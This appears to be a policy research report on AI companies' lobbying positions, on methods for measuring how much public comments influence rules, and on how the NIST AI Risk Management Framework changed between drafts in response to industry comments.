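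Anthropic's proposal was narrower than a general testing law because it was conditional and covered only national security. But Anthropic was still asking for a legal duty on itself, which is rare in these letters.

The companies also split over open-weight models. Meta called open-source AI "the foundation of continued U.S. leadership" and argued that export controls on open weights would weaken the United States and help China. IBM thought open models were safer because more people could find and fix their flaws. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights" and warned that the theft of even one frontier model could undermine existing controls on AI exports. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one.

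These positions fit the companies' businesses. Meta was then giving away the weights of its Llama models, while Anthropic sold access to models whose weights it kept private. But each side also has a serious argument. Researchers can inspect and adapt an open model without the developer's permission, but so can malicious users, who can also remove its safeguards. Carvão and colleagues also say Amazon sees openness as a vulnerability, but the passage they quote from its letter is about using AI for cyber defence, so it is weak evidence of Amazon's view on open models.

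Venture capital firms also differ from companies that sell software to other businesses. Microsoft argued that customers will adopt AI widely only if they trust it, and companies such as IBM and Workday presented documentation and risk management as part of a good product. *Our Letter on the AI Action Plan in the U.S* describes a letter that the venture firm True Ventures wrote with help from start-up founders. In the letter, the firm called requirements to assess an algorithm's impact a "gut punch to startups" and opposed making developers pay for harms that others cause with their models. Perault similarly said on a Lawfare podcast that such assessments require larger teams or money to hire outside help.

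Both groups have commercial reasons for their views. A large vendor may already employ the staff who would write an impact assessment, and its customers may ask for one anyway. A start-up with ten employees would have to take engineers off its product to write one. But the division does not follow company size exactly, since OpenAI and Meta often sided with the venture firms. The Harvard analysis places Amazon on both sides, describing it as accelerationist but also as supporting risk-based governance.

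Trade associations' letters can hide these disagreements. Carvão and colleagues found that the letters tended to reflect the views of established technology companies more than those of venture capitalists. An official who assumes that an association's letter represents the whole industry may therefore learn little about what start-ups want.

### Do companies favour voluntary standards to avoid oversight?

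*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use safety work to steer regulators towards voluntary standards and self-governance. The paper builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Wu saw lobbying as the main way to change a law, but Yew and Judge think technical practices, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, can serve the same purpose.

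They describe a loop. Companies promise to add safeguards if tests show a model has reached a certain level of ability, and present the tests as rigorous enough to support that promise. The companies also call the science of testing "nascent", which gives lawmakers a reason to wait and fund more research. That research then makes the voluntary promises look more credible. OpenAI used this language in a 2023 response to a request for comment, and Anthropic's chief executive used it in his 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, an earlier bill on advanced models.

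Yew and Judge also report that Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, arguing that such software was vital to innovation. The final Act exempted open-source systems, with some exceptions. The law closely matches Google's request, although others also had reason to want the exemption.

The paper shows how safety work can help a company that wants to avoid binding rules, but it does not show that companies do the work for that reason. Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that the practices fail to protect people. The two claims about testing are also compatible, because a test can be good enough to prompt precautions but too crude to determine whether a company has broken the law.

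Anthropic's 2025 letter also fits the theory poorly. If the company had stressed the immaturity of testing only to escape regulation, it would have had little reason to ask for mandatory tests a year later. The theory is more plausible for companies that call testing essential but oppose every requirement to do it, though their letters alone are not enough to establish their motives.

### Do companies favour strict rules to burden rivals?

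The opposite suspicion is that some companies want strict rules because their competitors would find them harder to follow. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a congressional hearing that an agency should license the development of large AI models and require safety tests before their release. Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* interprets this as an attempt to limit the number of companies in the market.

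This suspicion rests on well-established economic theory. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a specific technology tend to entrench its leading companies. Those companies gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses so little that few have a reason to fight it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, applies the older theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", with AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and illegal sellers supported for profit.

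Ball doubts that this is the main danger. He writes that in recent decades technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" that keep out competitors. He thinks large technology firms have more often exploited existing laws than sought new barriers. He worries more about professions that AI threatens, such as teachers and lawyers. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagines a teachers' union pressing a new AI safety agency to investigate models that parents use for home schooling.

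Ball offers this as a general observation without counting lobbying campaigns, and Altman's proposal is an obvious counterexample. Ball's own role in the debate is also relevant, because he later became the primary staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, according to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*.

Even so, the 2025 letters support Ball's position more than his opponents'. Carvão and colleagues quote no company request for a licensing system, and most of the requests they quote are for fewer rules. The best candidate for a rule that would burden rivals is the export restriction Anthropic requested on some model weights, which would affect Anthropic little but could hurt companies that publish their models. But anyone who sincerely feared that foreign adversaries would misuse those models would make the same request.

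Accusations of regulatory capture can also be self-serving. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies its title to companies that make the accusation in order to defeat regulation. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups and would benefit if lawmakers believed that rules on AI models help only large incumbents. The details of a proposal are better evidence than either side's account of the other's motives. A licence that every new developer must obtain would protect existing companies, while duties that apply only above a high revenue threshold fall mainly on those companies.

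### Which positions have moved?

Some companies had changed their requests by 2025. OpenAI's Altman proposed licensing in 2023, but the company later asked for voluntary partnership and preemption. Anthropic changed less. Its 2024 letter on SB 1047 warned against legislating "too prescriptively, too early", which is compatible with its support for a narrow testing requirement the following year.

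Andreessen Horowitz has changed its position since its 2025 submission. In January 2025 Perault wrote that policy should focus on how people use AI and not regulate its development. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which the firm published later, asks Congress to take the lead in regulating model development and to set a national transparency standard. Developers would have to disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, its intended use, the languages it supports and its terms of use. The paper also suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control.

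The change is limited. The proposed disclosures would not include safety test results, and the government would do the security testing, whereas Anthropic had asked that developers be required to do it. On preemption, a16z still wants Congress to govern how companies build models and to leave states free to punish harmful uses.

The firm would also exempt "less powerful models" from the transparency standard. Lawmakers would then need a way to measure a model's power and a cut-off above which the standard applies. Training compute is one such measure, but the firm had opposed rules based on it, and the paper does not propose an alternative.

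## How do researchers measure the influence of comments, and what have they found?

Researchers usually start by comparing what a group asked for with the final text. The comparison shows whether the group got what it wanted but not why, so careful studies also use evidence such as copied wording, internal records or interviews. Research on binding federal rules shows that agencies often change a text in ways commenters requested, though few of these studies can show that a comment caused a change. Several have also found that businesses do better than other commenters.

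### Scoring a list of requests

The basic measure is preference attainment, or how far a final text matches what a group asked for. To calculate it, a researcher reads the group's comment and lists every change it requested, along with any part of the draft it asked the government to keep. The researcher then checks the final text and marks each request as met (1), partly met (0.5) or unmet (0). Some requests matter far more than others, so each one also gets a weight. The score is the weighted share of requests met:

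score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here m is the mark for a request and w is its weight. The table shows the formula applied to an invented company that commented on a draft rule about AI incidents.

| Request | Result | Mark | Weight | Mark × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the yearly outside audit | Audit stays | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Extend the reporting deadline from 3 days to 15 | Deadline becomes 7 days | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
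| Clarify the definition of "developer" | Definition clarified | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept reports by email | Email accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted marks add up to 3.5 and the weights to 10, so the company's score is 35%. If all four requests counted equally, the score would be 62.5%, which would hide the company's defeat on the issue it cared about most.

There is no objective source for the weights. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites climate policy research in which small differences in weights led to large differences in conclusions. Researchers can guard against this by publishing their weights and also reporting the unweighted score.

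Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, instead rates each commenter's success from +2, when the agency met most of the commenter's requests, to −2, when the rule moved decidedly the other way. This scale has the advantage of recording losses. The formula above gives the same zero to a company whose request the agency ignored and a company that asked for a longer deadline and got a shorter one.

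Judge-Lord also starts from the commenters' requests, which lets them define the issues. Balla and colleagues, whose work the study reviews, instead checked each rule for changes in five features they had chosen beforehand, such as the number of regulated entities and the compliance deadlines. A fixed list makes rules easier to compare, but it can miss the issues a particular group cared about. Starting from the requests avoids that problem but misses issues that matter to people who never commented.

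### Measuring movement on a scale

Some changes are matters of degree, and a researcher can place them on a line. Suppose that 0 stands for no reporting duties and 10 for very strict ones. An agency's draft sits at 8, a company's ideal is 2, and the final rule lands at 5. The text has moved three of the six points between the draft and the company's ideal, or half the way:

(8 − 5) / (8 − 2) = 0.5

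This calculation uses the draft as its starting point. The company may care more about what would happen if the agency issued no rule, which researchers call the reversion point. If existing law sits at 1, the company would be one point from its ideal without a new rule but is three points away under the final rule, so it would have been better off with no rule even though it moved the draft in its favor.

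*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014), a methodological study of lobbying in the European Union, found that assessments of lobbying success differed depending on whether they included the reversion point, which is the policy that would apply if no new one were adopted. Different ways of including it led to largely similar findings.

The numbers on such a line look more precise than they are, because a reader has to judge where each text belongs. A rule can also move towards a company's position on deadlines and away from its position on audits, so each issue needs its own line.

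### When a high score misleads

Suppose the deadline in the invented rule moved from 3 days to 7 because a hospital association showed that its members could not investigate an incident in 3 days. The company would still get its half mark, even if no official had read its letter. Adding up the scores of everyone who wanted a longer deadline would also count that one change several times. Judge-Lord reduces this double counting by grouping organisations that lobby together into coalitions and scoring each coalition, but a change still counts twice if two separate coalitions wanted it.

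A group can also earn a high score by asking for changes the agency can easily accept. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* examined US rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made a change more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy. Objections to a rule's legal basis drew much more detailed replies than other comments but rarely led to policy changes.

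Events outside the comment period sometimes decide the outcome. A new statute, a court ruling or an election can force an agency to change its draft. In Judge-Lord's data, corporations overwhelmingly opposed rules proposed under President Obama and were more supportive of those proposed under President Trump. When a new administration reused an old docket number, its policy usually reversed the earlier one, and many organisations switched between support and opposition. A company's score could therefore jump after an election even if its lobbying had not improved.

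White House review is another possible cause of changes between a draft rule and the final version. *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, describes a study by Haeder and Yackee of lobbying at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which conducts the review. More lobbying there was associated with more extensive changes to the rules. If a company files a comment and also meets White House staff, comparing the draft and final texts can't show whether the comment or the meeting influenced the rule.

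Agencies also revise much text that nobody has commented on. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used AI tools to break proposed Environmental Protection Agency rules from 2010 to 2022 into 12,243 separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. Their software found comments on only 684 of these obligations, yet the agency revised about half of the 12,243. Even if it revised all 684, roughly nine in ten of the revised obligations had no comment that the software could find.

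The true share is probably lower, because the researchers could analyse only about a third of the comments in these rulemakings. This was partly because many commenters, as organisations often do, had put their text in attachments. The researchers recovered 1,634 comments from attachments, but others were left out. The finding is still a reason for caution, because when a revision matches a request, the agency might have made that revision anyway.

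### Looking for copied text

Wording copied from a comment is usually better evidence of influence than an outcome that matches what the commenter asked for. Text-reuse detection looks for phrases that appear in both a comment and the final text but not in the draft. Phrases from the draft must be excluded because commenters often quote it.

Judge-Lord used a version of this technique to find form letters, first deleting from each comment every ten-word phrase that also appeared in the proposed rule, then linking comments that still shared a ten-word phrase with at least 99 others. Every ten-word phrase that appeared in more than a few comments turned out to come from the proposal or from a campaign's template. Researchers can use the same kind of comparison to connect a comment with a final rule.

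Spangher and colleagues searched final rules on all subjects for commenters' wording. They found that agencies borrowed wording from 26% of the comments that the software had matched to a new provision, compared with about 11% of those it had matched to a modified one. This may be because an agency writing a new provision has no earlier wording to keep. People who reviewed a sample without seeing the model's labels confirmed 80% of the cases it had labelled as direct borrowing.

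Measuring text reuse misses some of the changes companies want most. If a company persuades an agency to delete an audit requirement, there are no shared words to find. The method can also miss an idea that an agency adopts in its own words.

Text reuse can also suggest influence where there was none, particularly in state bills, which often borrow from one another. A sentence in both a company's letter and an Illinois bill, for example, may have come from an earlier California bill. Carvão, Adler and colleagues describe a project by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University that examined 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, partly to trace how language spreads between them.

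### Reconstructing a decision

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, sets preference attainment beside two other approaches, process tracing and attributed influence.

A researcher who uses process tracing reconstructs a decision by dating every available draft, letter, meeting and internal memo, then looking for evidence that a request reached officials and changed what they did. If a change appears in a draft from March, a letter sent in April did not cause it. A memo that recommends new wording and cites a company's letter as the reason would be strong evidence that the letter influenced the decision. The method is slow and depends on records that governments often keep private, so it suits studies of single decisions better than large samples.

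Attributed influence is what participants say, usually in interviews or surveys, about who affected the outcome. They may know about phone calls and disagreements that left no public record. But officials have reasons to deny that lobbyists swayed them, and lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their success to clients.

The Federal Trade Commission's "Do Not Call" rule, which restricted telemarketing, is an example of what interviews can add. Judge-Lord reports that officials expected the industry's allies in Congress to block the rule. Thousands of people, encouraged by advocacy groups, then wrote in support. Officials later said the response had "scared off" the members of Congress the industry was relying on, and the following year Congress confirmed the agency's authority in law.

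Comparing the texts would show only that consumer groups got the rule they wanted. In the interviews, officials said the comments worked by changing the behaviour of Congress. Their account may be unreliable, because they gave it in 2018, more than a decade after the events, and had reason to describe their rule as the people's choice.

Dür concludes that every approach to measuring influence has shortcomings, but that researchers should not exaggerate the difficulty. He recommends combining methods and collecting more data.

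### Using language models to code texts

Reading comments by hand limits the size of a study, so researchers increasingly use language models. The models usually extract the individual requirements from a rule, match each comment to the requirements it discusses, and label what happened to each requirement in the final text. An error at any stage affects the result, so researchers need to check every stage against human readers' judgments.

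Fan and Yao checked 66 obligations extracted from one rule and accepted 95% of them. They also labelled 100 pairs of comments and obligations without seeing the software's answers. Their labels for whether the comment addressed the obligation agreed with the software's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The last stage, deciding whether the agency had merely edited an obligation or changed its substance, went badly. The researchers used software that scores how similar two sentences are, which can fail because a small edit can make a large legal difference. For example, changing "within 30 days" to "within 90 days" leaves a sentence almost identical but gives companies three times as long to comply.

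The researchers judged each pair by whether a regulated company would behave differently under the new text, and they disagreed with each other on only 6 of 150 pairs. The software's agreement with their final labels on edits and real changes was just 0.137. Of the 116 revised obligations that had drawn the most comments, the software classed 58 as mere edits, but the researchers classed only 15 that way.

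Large automated studies can also be accurate on average but unreliable for particular agencies. Spangher and colleagues had people check 50 labels from each of 11 steps in their system and found 95% correct. But one of their matching models performed very poorly at six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, where the researchers had few correct matches to test it on. They also obtained usable text from only 43% of the comments sent to NIST, the agency that wrote the AI RMF. This was the lowest rate of any agency in their study.

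General-purpose chatbots may have trouble with policies that pursue several aims. Carvão, Adler and colleagues built a scoring guide with 31 items in five areas: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. Their tool converts policy passages and guide items into lists of numbers to measure how close each passage is in meaning to each item. They then asked six commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score policies from 0 to 100 with the same guide.

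Several of the models gave nearly all the weight to a policy's main subject. For the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law on competition among large online platforms, the researchers' tool scored the law 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both scored it 100 for antitrust, and 2.5 and 0 respectively for industrial policy. The researchers conclude that commercial models "flatten" policies, capturing the headline subject but losing the rest. GPT-5.2, Claude and Kimi K2.5 spread their scores more widely.

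Flattening would be a serious problem in a study of company influence. A company may accept a bill's main purpose but fight over one exemption, and a model that focuses mainly on the purpose could miss the company's success.

The experiment doesn't show that the researchers' tool is more accurate, because they had no independent human scores to compare with either set of results. Most of the tool's scores fall between 40 and 65, and the researchers acknowledge that their technique tends to compress scores, which could hide differences between policies. On average, the tool even rated their 20 model safety policies slightly higher on national security than on safety. The researchers also used only one prompt, and newer models have since replaced those they tested.

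Their tool also measures whether a policy discusses a subject, not what the policy requires. A clause that exempts companies from audits could score as highly on auditing as one that imposes them. The tool can therefore help researchers find relevant passages, but it can't show whether a company's request succeeded.

A model may also label comments from some groups more accurately than comments from others. When Spangher and colleagues had models write comments on proposed rules, most models' comments agreed most often with those from government or industry and least often with those from labour unions. Labelling other people's comments is a different task, but researchers who use models for it should report accuracy separately for each type of commenter.

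### Questions to ask about a change

These problems suggest five questions to ask before crediting a change to a company's comment.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| What did the earlier draft say? | A comment on a draft cannot have caused something the draft already contained. |
| Who asked for the change? | If universities or advocacy groups made the same request, the company may have made no difference. |
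| Who opposed it? | A contested win is better evidence of influence than a change nobody minded. |
| What reason did officials give? | A reply that accepts the company's argument connects the comment to the change. |
| What else could explain it? | A new law, a court ruling, an election or a private meeting may have caused the change. |

Officials' stated reasons deserve some weight because agencies' replies to comments tend to match what they do to the text. In the responses that Spangher and colleagues analysed, agencies agreed with 25% of the comments, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. They took up a comment's wording 74% of the time when they agreed with it, and less than 3% of the time when they disagreed. The replies are weaker evidence of what changed an official's mind.

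Researchers need to scrutinise unchanged text as carefully as changes. If a company asks an agency to keep a favourable clause and the clause survives, the agency may never have considered removing it. In such cases, it is especially useful to check whether anyone was pressing for its removal.

### Do businesses have more influence on federal rules?

Tran and colleagues list Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) among the early studies that found little evidence that industry gained disproportionate influence by taking part.

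In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence was also greater when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

This is the best-known evidence for a business advantage, but it comes from comparing comments with outcomes. Judge-Lord calls such comparisons the standard approach and notes that they don't establish what caused the outcomes. The rules studied are also more than 20 years old.

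Part of businesses' advantage may come from filing more comments. The Center for Progressive Reform, which argues that industry dominates the regulatory process, cites a 2006 study of 40 rules from the same years at four agencies that deal with labour and transport. Businesses filed 57% of the comments, governments 19%, and other non-business groups and individuals 22%.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters found a greater imbalance in their study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings on toxic substances. *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that regulated companies sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. The groups that stood to benefit from the rules filed only a few general comments. The article treats this as proof of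 a systemic bias in favour of regulated firms. However, its figures measure only participation, and an agency that hears almost entirely from industry can still refuse what industry wants.

Groups other than businesses also succeed. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes research by Dwidar, who found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. A letter from technology companies alone may therefore have less influence than one they sign with hospitals or universities.

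Fan and Yao's study of individual obligations raises doubts about whether comments drive most changes. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. Among obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The overall gap may be partly because heavily debated rules change more in general.

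Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference to whether the agency revised it. The agency revised 62% of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter. If the agency had followed commenters' wishes, it should have revised the opposed obligations more often. The comparison is imperfect because the same obligation can have both supporters and opponents. It also counts any revision, including one that made an obligation stricter when the opponents wanted it weaker.

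Fan and Yao also found that organisations were the main commenters on 87% of the heavily discussed obligations that the agency only edited, compared with 57% of those it changed in substance. This is weak evidence that organisations win mainly cosmetic changes, because the first group contained only 15 obligations and the researchers guessed who had written each comment from its title. Under a stricter way of identifying organisations, they were the main commenters on only 4 of 111 obligations, too few for a comparison. The result also provides little evidence about industry, because "organisations" includes environmental groups as well as companies.

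### Do thousands of letters help?

Researchers can use mass comment campaigns to study whether a large number of public comments can offset industry's technical expertise. These campaigns also occur in AI policy. For example, Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters, one from an animation artist and one from the owner of an animation company, that accuse AI companies of seeking special exemptions from copyright law.

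According to Judge-Lord's review, Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 campaigns on 22 Environmental Protection Agency rules. They found that the agency was more likely to refer to detailed comments from interest groups than to form letters, and that several kinds of policy change matched the detailed comments better.

Judge-Lord argues that this comparison is unfair to campaigns, because the group behind the form letters often sends its own technical comment as well. The letters are meant to add political weight to that comment. A fairer test would compare how well coalitions do with and without a campaign.

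Judge-Lord drew a random sample of 31 rules with mass campaigns and added 45 rules on which the same organisations had commented without a mass campaign. He found little evidence that campaigns directly increased a coalition's success. Coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress, but those members disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions. Campaigns were associated with more involvement from Congress, so they may still help indirectly, as in the "Do Not Call" case.

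Campaigns could appear ineffective because groups use them on the rules that are hardest to change, so the result doesn't prove that they are useless. A group may decide whether to run a campaign based on how likely it thinks it is to win. Public interest groups also use campaigns to recruit members and build support, sometimes on rules they have little hope of changing.

*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) gives a different picture of Congress's role, based on comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, between 2010 and 2022. The agency was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members than to others, but it was more responsive to higher-quality comments. But Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, while Judge-Lord measured whether a coalition got what it wanted. An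 agency might cite the best-argued comments and still give the most powerful politicians what they want.

### Agencies often cite comments they reject

Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined whether agencies acted on the comments they cited in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Its main result, as reported by Tran and colleagues, is that about two-thirds of these citations came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

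Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. This fits their duty to respond to significant comments.

Counting citations would therefore tend to exaggerate the influence of well-resourced commenters. It could also understate their influence in some cases, because a commenter who asked an agency to keep its draft can succeed without any change to the text. A third of citations did come with a change, but the agency may have had other reasons for making it.

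### Why voluntary guidance and bills may be different

Most of this research concerns binding federal rules, and there are good reasons to doubt that its findings apply directly to the AI RMF or to state bills.

Agencies that write binding rules have a legal duty to answer significant comments, which puts pressure on them. NIST faces little of that pressure when it revises voluntary guidance. But companies can ignore a voluntary framework they dislike, so an agency that wants them to use it has a practical reason to accommodate them. Industry could therefore have either more or less influence over voluntary guidance than over binding rules.

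Researchers also have less evidence to work with. A study like Love's depends on agencies' published replies to comments, which NIST did not provide for the drafts of its framework. Some of the software is also poorly suited to voluntary documents. Fan and Yao's extraction method searches for words that create or permit legal duties, such as "must", "shall" and "may", so it would miss much of a document that lists what organisations "should" consider.

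Influence is even harder to measure for requests for information, because there may be no draft to compare with the final policy. Tran and colleagues say they could not test whether the evidence in comments had any effect because many AI dockets have not yet produced a regulation.

State bills have successive versions, so researchers can see when a clause changed. But a company's letter is a small part of the legislative process. Legislators negotiate with governors, party leaders and one another, and they can trade a concession on an AI bill for support on an unrelated one. They also think about elections and donors.

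The reversion point also matters more for bills, which often fail. If a company wants no law and the legislature passes a weakened one, researchers would count the result as a success for the company if they compared it with the original bill, but as a defeat if they compared it with the previous state of the law.

### When does influence amount to capture?

Even proof that a company changed a rule would not establish regulatory capture, because the public may want the same change. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's warning, in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), against inferring capture just because a rule matches one group's preferences.

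Carpenter asks for more evidence from anyone who alleges capture. They should first describe what the public interest required, in enough detail that others could dispute it. They should then show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

Comment records are most useful for the last step, because they contain dated statements of what companies wanted. They are much less useful for defining the public interest. In the invented example, the final rule moved from 8 to 5 on the strictness scale, towards the company's ideal. Whether that harmed the public depends on whether 8 was a better rule than 5, which can't be determined from the company's letter.

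The standard for showing capture is demanding, and critics of industry could reasonably object that it misses some real cases, because companies may act in private and the people who know their intentions have little reason to reveal them. But a weaker standard would make any rule that a company likes look suspicious, even one that the company's critics also wanted. The public interest is especially hard to define in AI policy, where experts disagree about how serious many of the risks are, so two researchers could agree on every fact about how a company changed a bill and still disagree about whether the legislature had been captured.

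## What changed between the drafts of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?

NIST made many of the changes that technology companies and their trade associations requested, and in a few places the final text closely follows their wording. But it rejected requests to shift responsibility from developers to their customers, and it told organisations to stop developing systems that present catastrophic risks. The comments also cannot explain why the framework is voluntary, which is the feature that matters most to companies.

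### What Congress had already decided

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) cites the Act as its mandate. A company that asked NIST for voluntary guidance in 2021 or 2022 was therefore asking for what Congress had already told NIST to produce.

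NIST changed its guidance on using the framework for legal purposes. In the first draft, NIST warned that nobody should use it "in any way to certify an AI system". In the second, NIST wrote that it was "not a compliance mechanism". Part 1 of version 1.0, which explains the framework's purpose and approach, contains neither statement. Companies could have had mixed feelings about this change. The disclaimers might have discouraged regulators from turning the guidance into duties, but they would also have fitted poorly with laws, such as the one in Texas, that offer a legal defence to companies that follow recognised guidance.

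Another change more clearly suited industry. The first draft listed "risk-based, resource efficient, and voluntary" among the qualities NIST was aiming for, and the second draft added "pro-innovation". Trade associations had stressed innovation in their letters, but NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and could easily have chosen the word itself.

### From the first questions to version 1.0

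NIST issued a request for information in July 2021 and received 106 responses. It published a concept paper that December and the first full draft on 17 March 2022, with comments due by 29 April. The second draft followed on 18 August, with comments due by 29 September. NIST announced version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 in a press release reproduced in Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Generative AI Profile and the order to revise the framework came later.

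NIST also summarised the responses to the RFI. Such a summary can show which subjects staff noticed, but staff decide what goes into it. It also predates the first draft, so it cannot show which requests changed the text. NIST's later descriptions of its process are even more general. It wrote that the second draft "reflects and incorporates the constructive feedback received", but did not link any edit to a commenter.

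The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, was one of the most persistent commenters. In its response to NIST's request for information, ITI (2021) warned that NIST seemed to be confusing a guide to trustworthy AI with a guide to managing risk. It argued that trustworthiness was only one part of risk management, but NIST kept trustworthiness at the centre of every draft. ITI also asked NIST to recognise that some AI risks cannot be measured effectively, a request it repeated in later rounds with more success.

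NIST lists about 90 entries for comments on the first draft and about 75 for the second. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Electronic Frontier Foundation appear only on the second list. Their comments on the second draft came too late to influence the changes made between March and August 2022, but they could have influenced version 1.0. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and researchers from UC Berkeley appear on both lists.

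Written comments were only one way to reach NIST's staff. Version 1.0 also credits three workshops, other public forums and "many small group meetings".

### How to group the features of trustworthy AI

The framework lists characteristics that make an AI system trustworthy. In the first draft, NIST sorted them into three classes. "Technical characteristics", such as accuracy and reliability, were under developers' direct control and suited to standard tests. "Socio-technical characteristics", such as privacy and safety, needed human judgment. Fairness, accountability and transparency were "guiding principles".

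ITI (2022) objected that nearly every aspect of an AI system has a socio-technical side because of the way AI interacts with society. It thought the separate classes were unhelpful and pointed out that NIST hardly used them in the rest of the draft. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued in its comment letter, *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022), that a focus on characteristics could obscure the specific risks of a system.

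NIST replaced the three classes with a single list of seven characteristics in the second draft and kept the list, with small changes, in version 1.0. The list covers validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST also wrote in version 1.0 that "all characteristics are socio-technical system attributes". ITI had made the same argument in its request, before the change. But dozens of others commented on the same draft, and an academic could easily have made the same point.

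NIST also posted copies of both drafts with notes from Avanade, a technology consultancy. Avanade wanted NIST to clearly distinguish security (the ability to prevent attacks) from resilience (the ability to keep working after something fails). NIST had treated them as one characteristic in the first draft but called them "related but distinct" in the second.

Avanade also disputed NIST's claim that trustworthiness and risk are "inversely related". A company can win trust by communicating better without making its system less risky, and a dangerous product such as a driverless car needs to be more trustworthy than a harmless one. NIST dropped the claim but kept the term "privacy-enhanced", which Avanade said sounded like a marketing slogan.

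### Risk tolerance and risks that nobody can measure

In all three versions, NIST let organisations decide how much risk to accept. The first draft did not "prescribe risk thresholds or values", and the later versions do not "prescribe risk tolerance". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly agreed with the first draft on this point. Its support might have helped the policy survive, but only if other commenters were pressing NIST to set limits.

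ITI's comments show that industry does not always want guidance to be as vague as possible. ITI asked NIST for criteria that organisations could use to judge for themselves how risky a particular use of AI is, though it did not want NIST to label whole sectors "high-risk". In its comments on the second draft, ITI complained that the criteria were still missing. Version 1.0 did not include them either. NIST told organisations to follow any criteria that already existed in their field and otherwise to "define reasonable risk tolerance".

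ITI had more success with its request to distinguish systems that affect people from those that don't. It argued that privacy risks are essential to consider in a hiring system but absent from one that passes weather data to another machine, so applying the same requirements to both would burden companies for no benefit. ITI had requested this distinction since the concept paper, but the second draft did not include it.

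In version 1.0, NIST added that systems which interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data may deserve lower priority at first. Its example, "data collected from the physical environment", resembles ITI's weather sensors. NIST also added a caution that ITI had not requested, that "non-human-facing AI systems can have downstream safety or social implications".

The final text follows ITI's letter even more closely on unmeasurable risks. ITI worried that people would treat a lack of data as a reason to halt a technology. It asked NIST to state that failing to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high. NIST added this statement, but also said that failing to measure a risk does not mean the risk is low.

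### Wording that appears in both comments and the final text

The ITI passage is one of several in version 1.0 that resemble wording proposed by commenters on the second draft. Another commenter sent NIST a table of replacement paragraphs for that draft. The document does not name its author, so it cannot safely be counted as an industry comment, but its concerns are those of an organisation that makes or sells AI. The commenter warned, for example, that too much attention to the negative aspects of AI would not help "the progression of AI products and services".

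The table sets some of the proposed wording beside version 1.0. None of these passages was in the second draft.

| Commenter | Proposed wording | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | Inability to measure risk "does not imply that an AI system poses high or infinite risk" | It does not imply that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk" |
| ITI | "current lack of industry consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" | "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" |
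| Unnamed | "With proper controls, AI systems can be used to fix inequitable outcomes" | "With proper controls, AI systems can mitigate and manage inequitable outcomes" |
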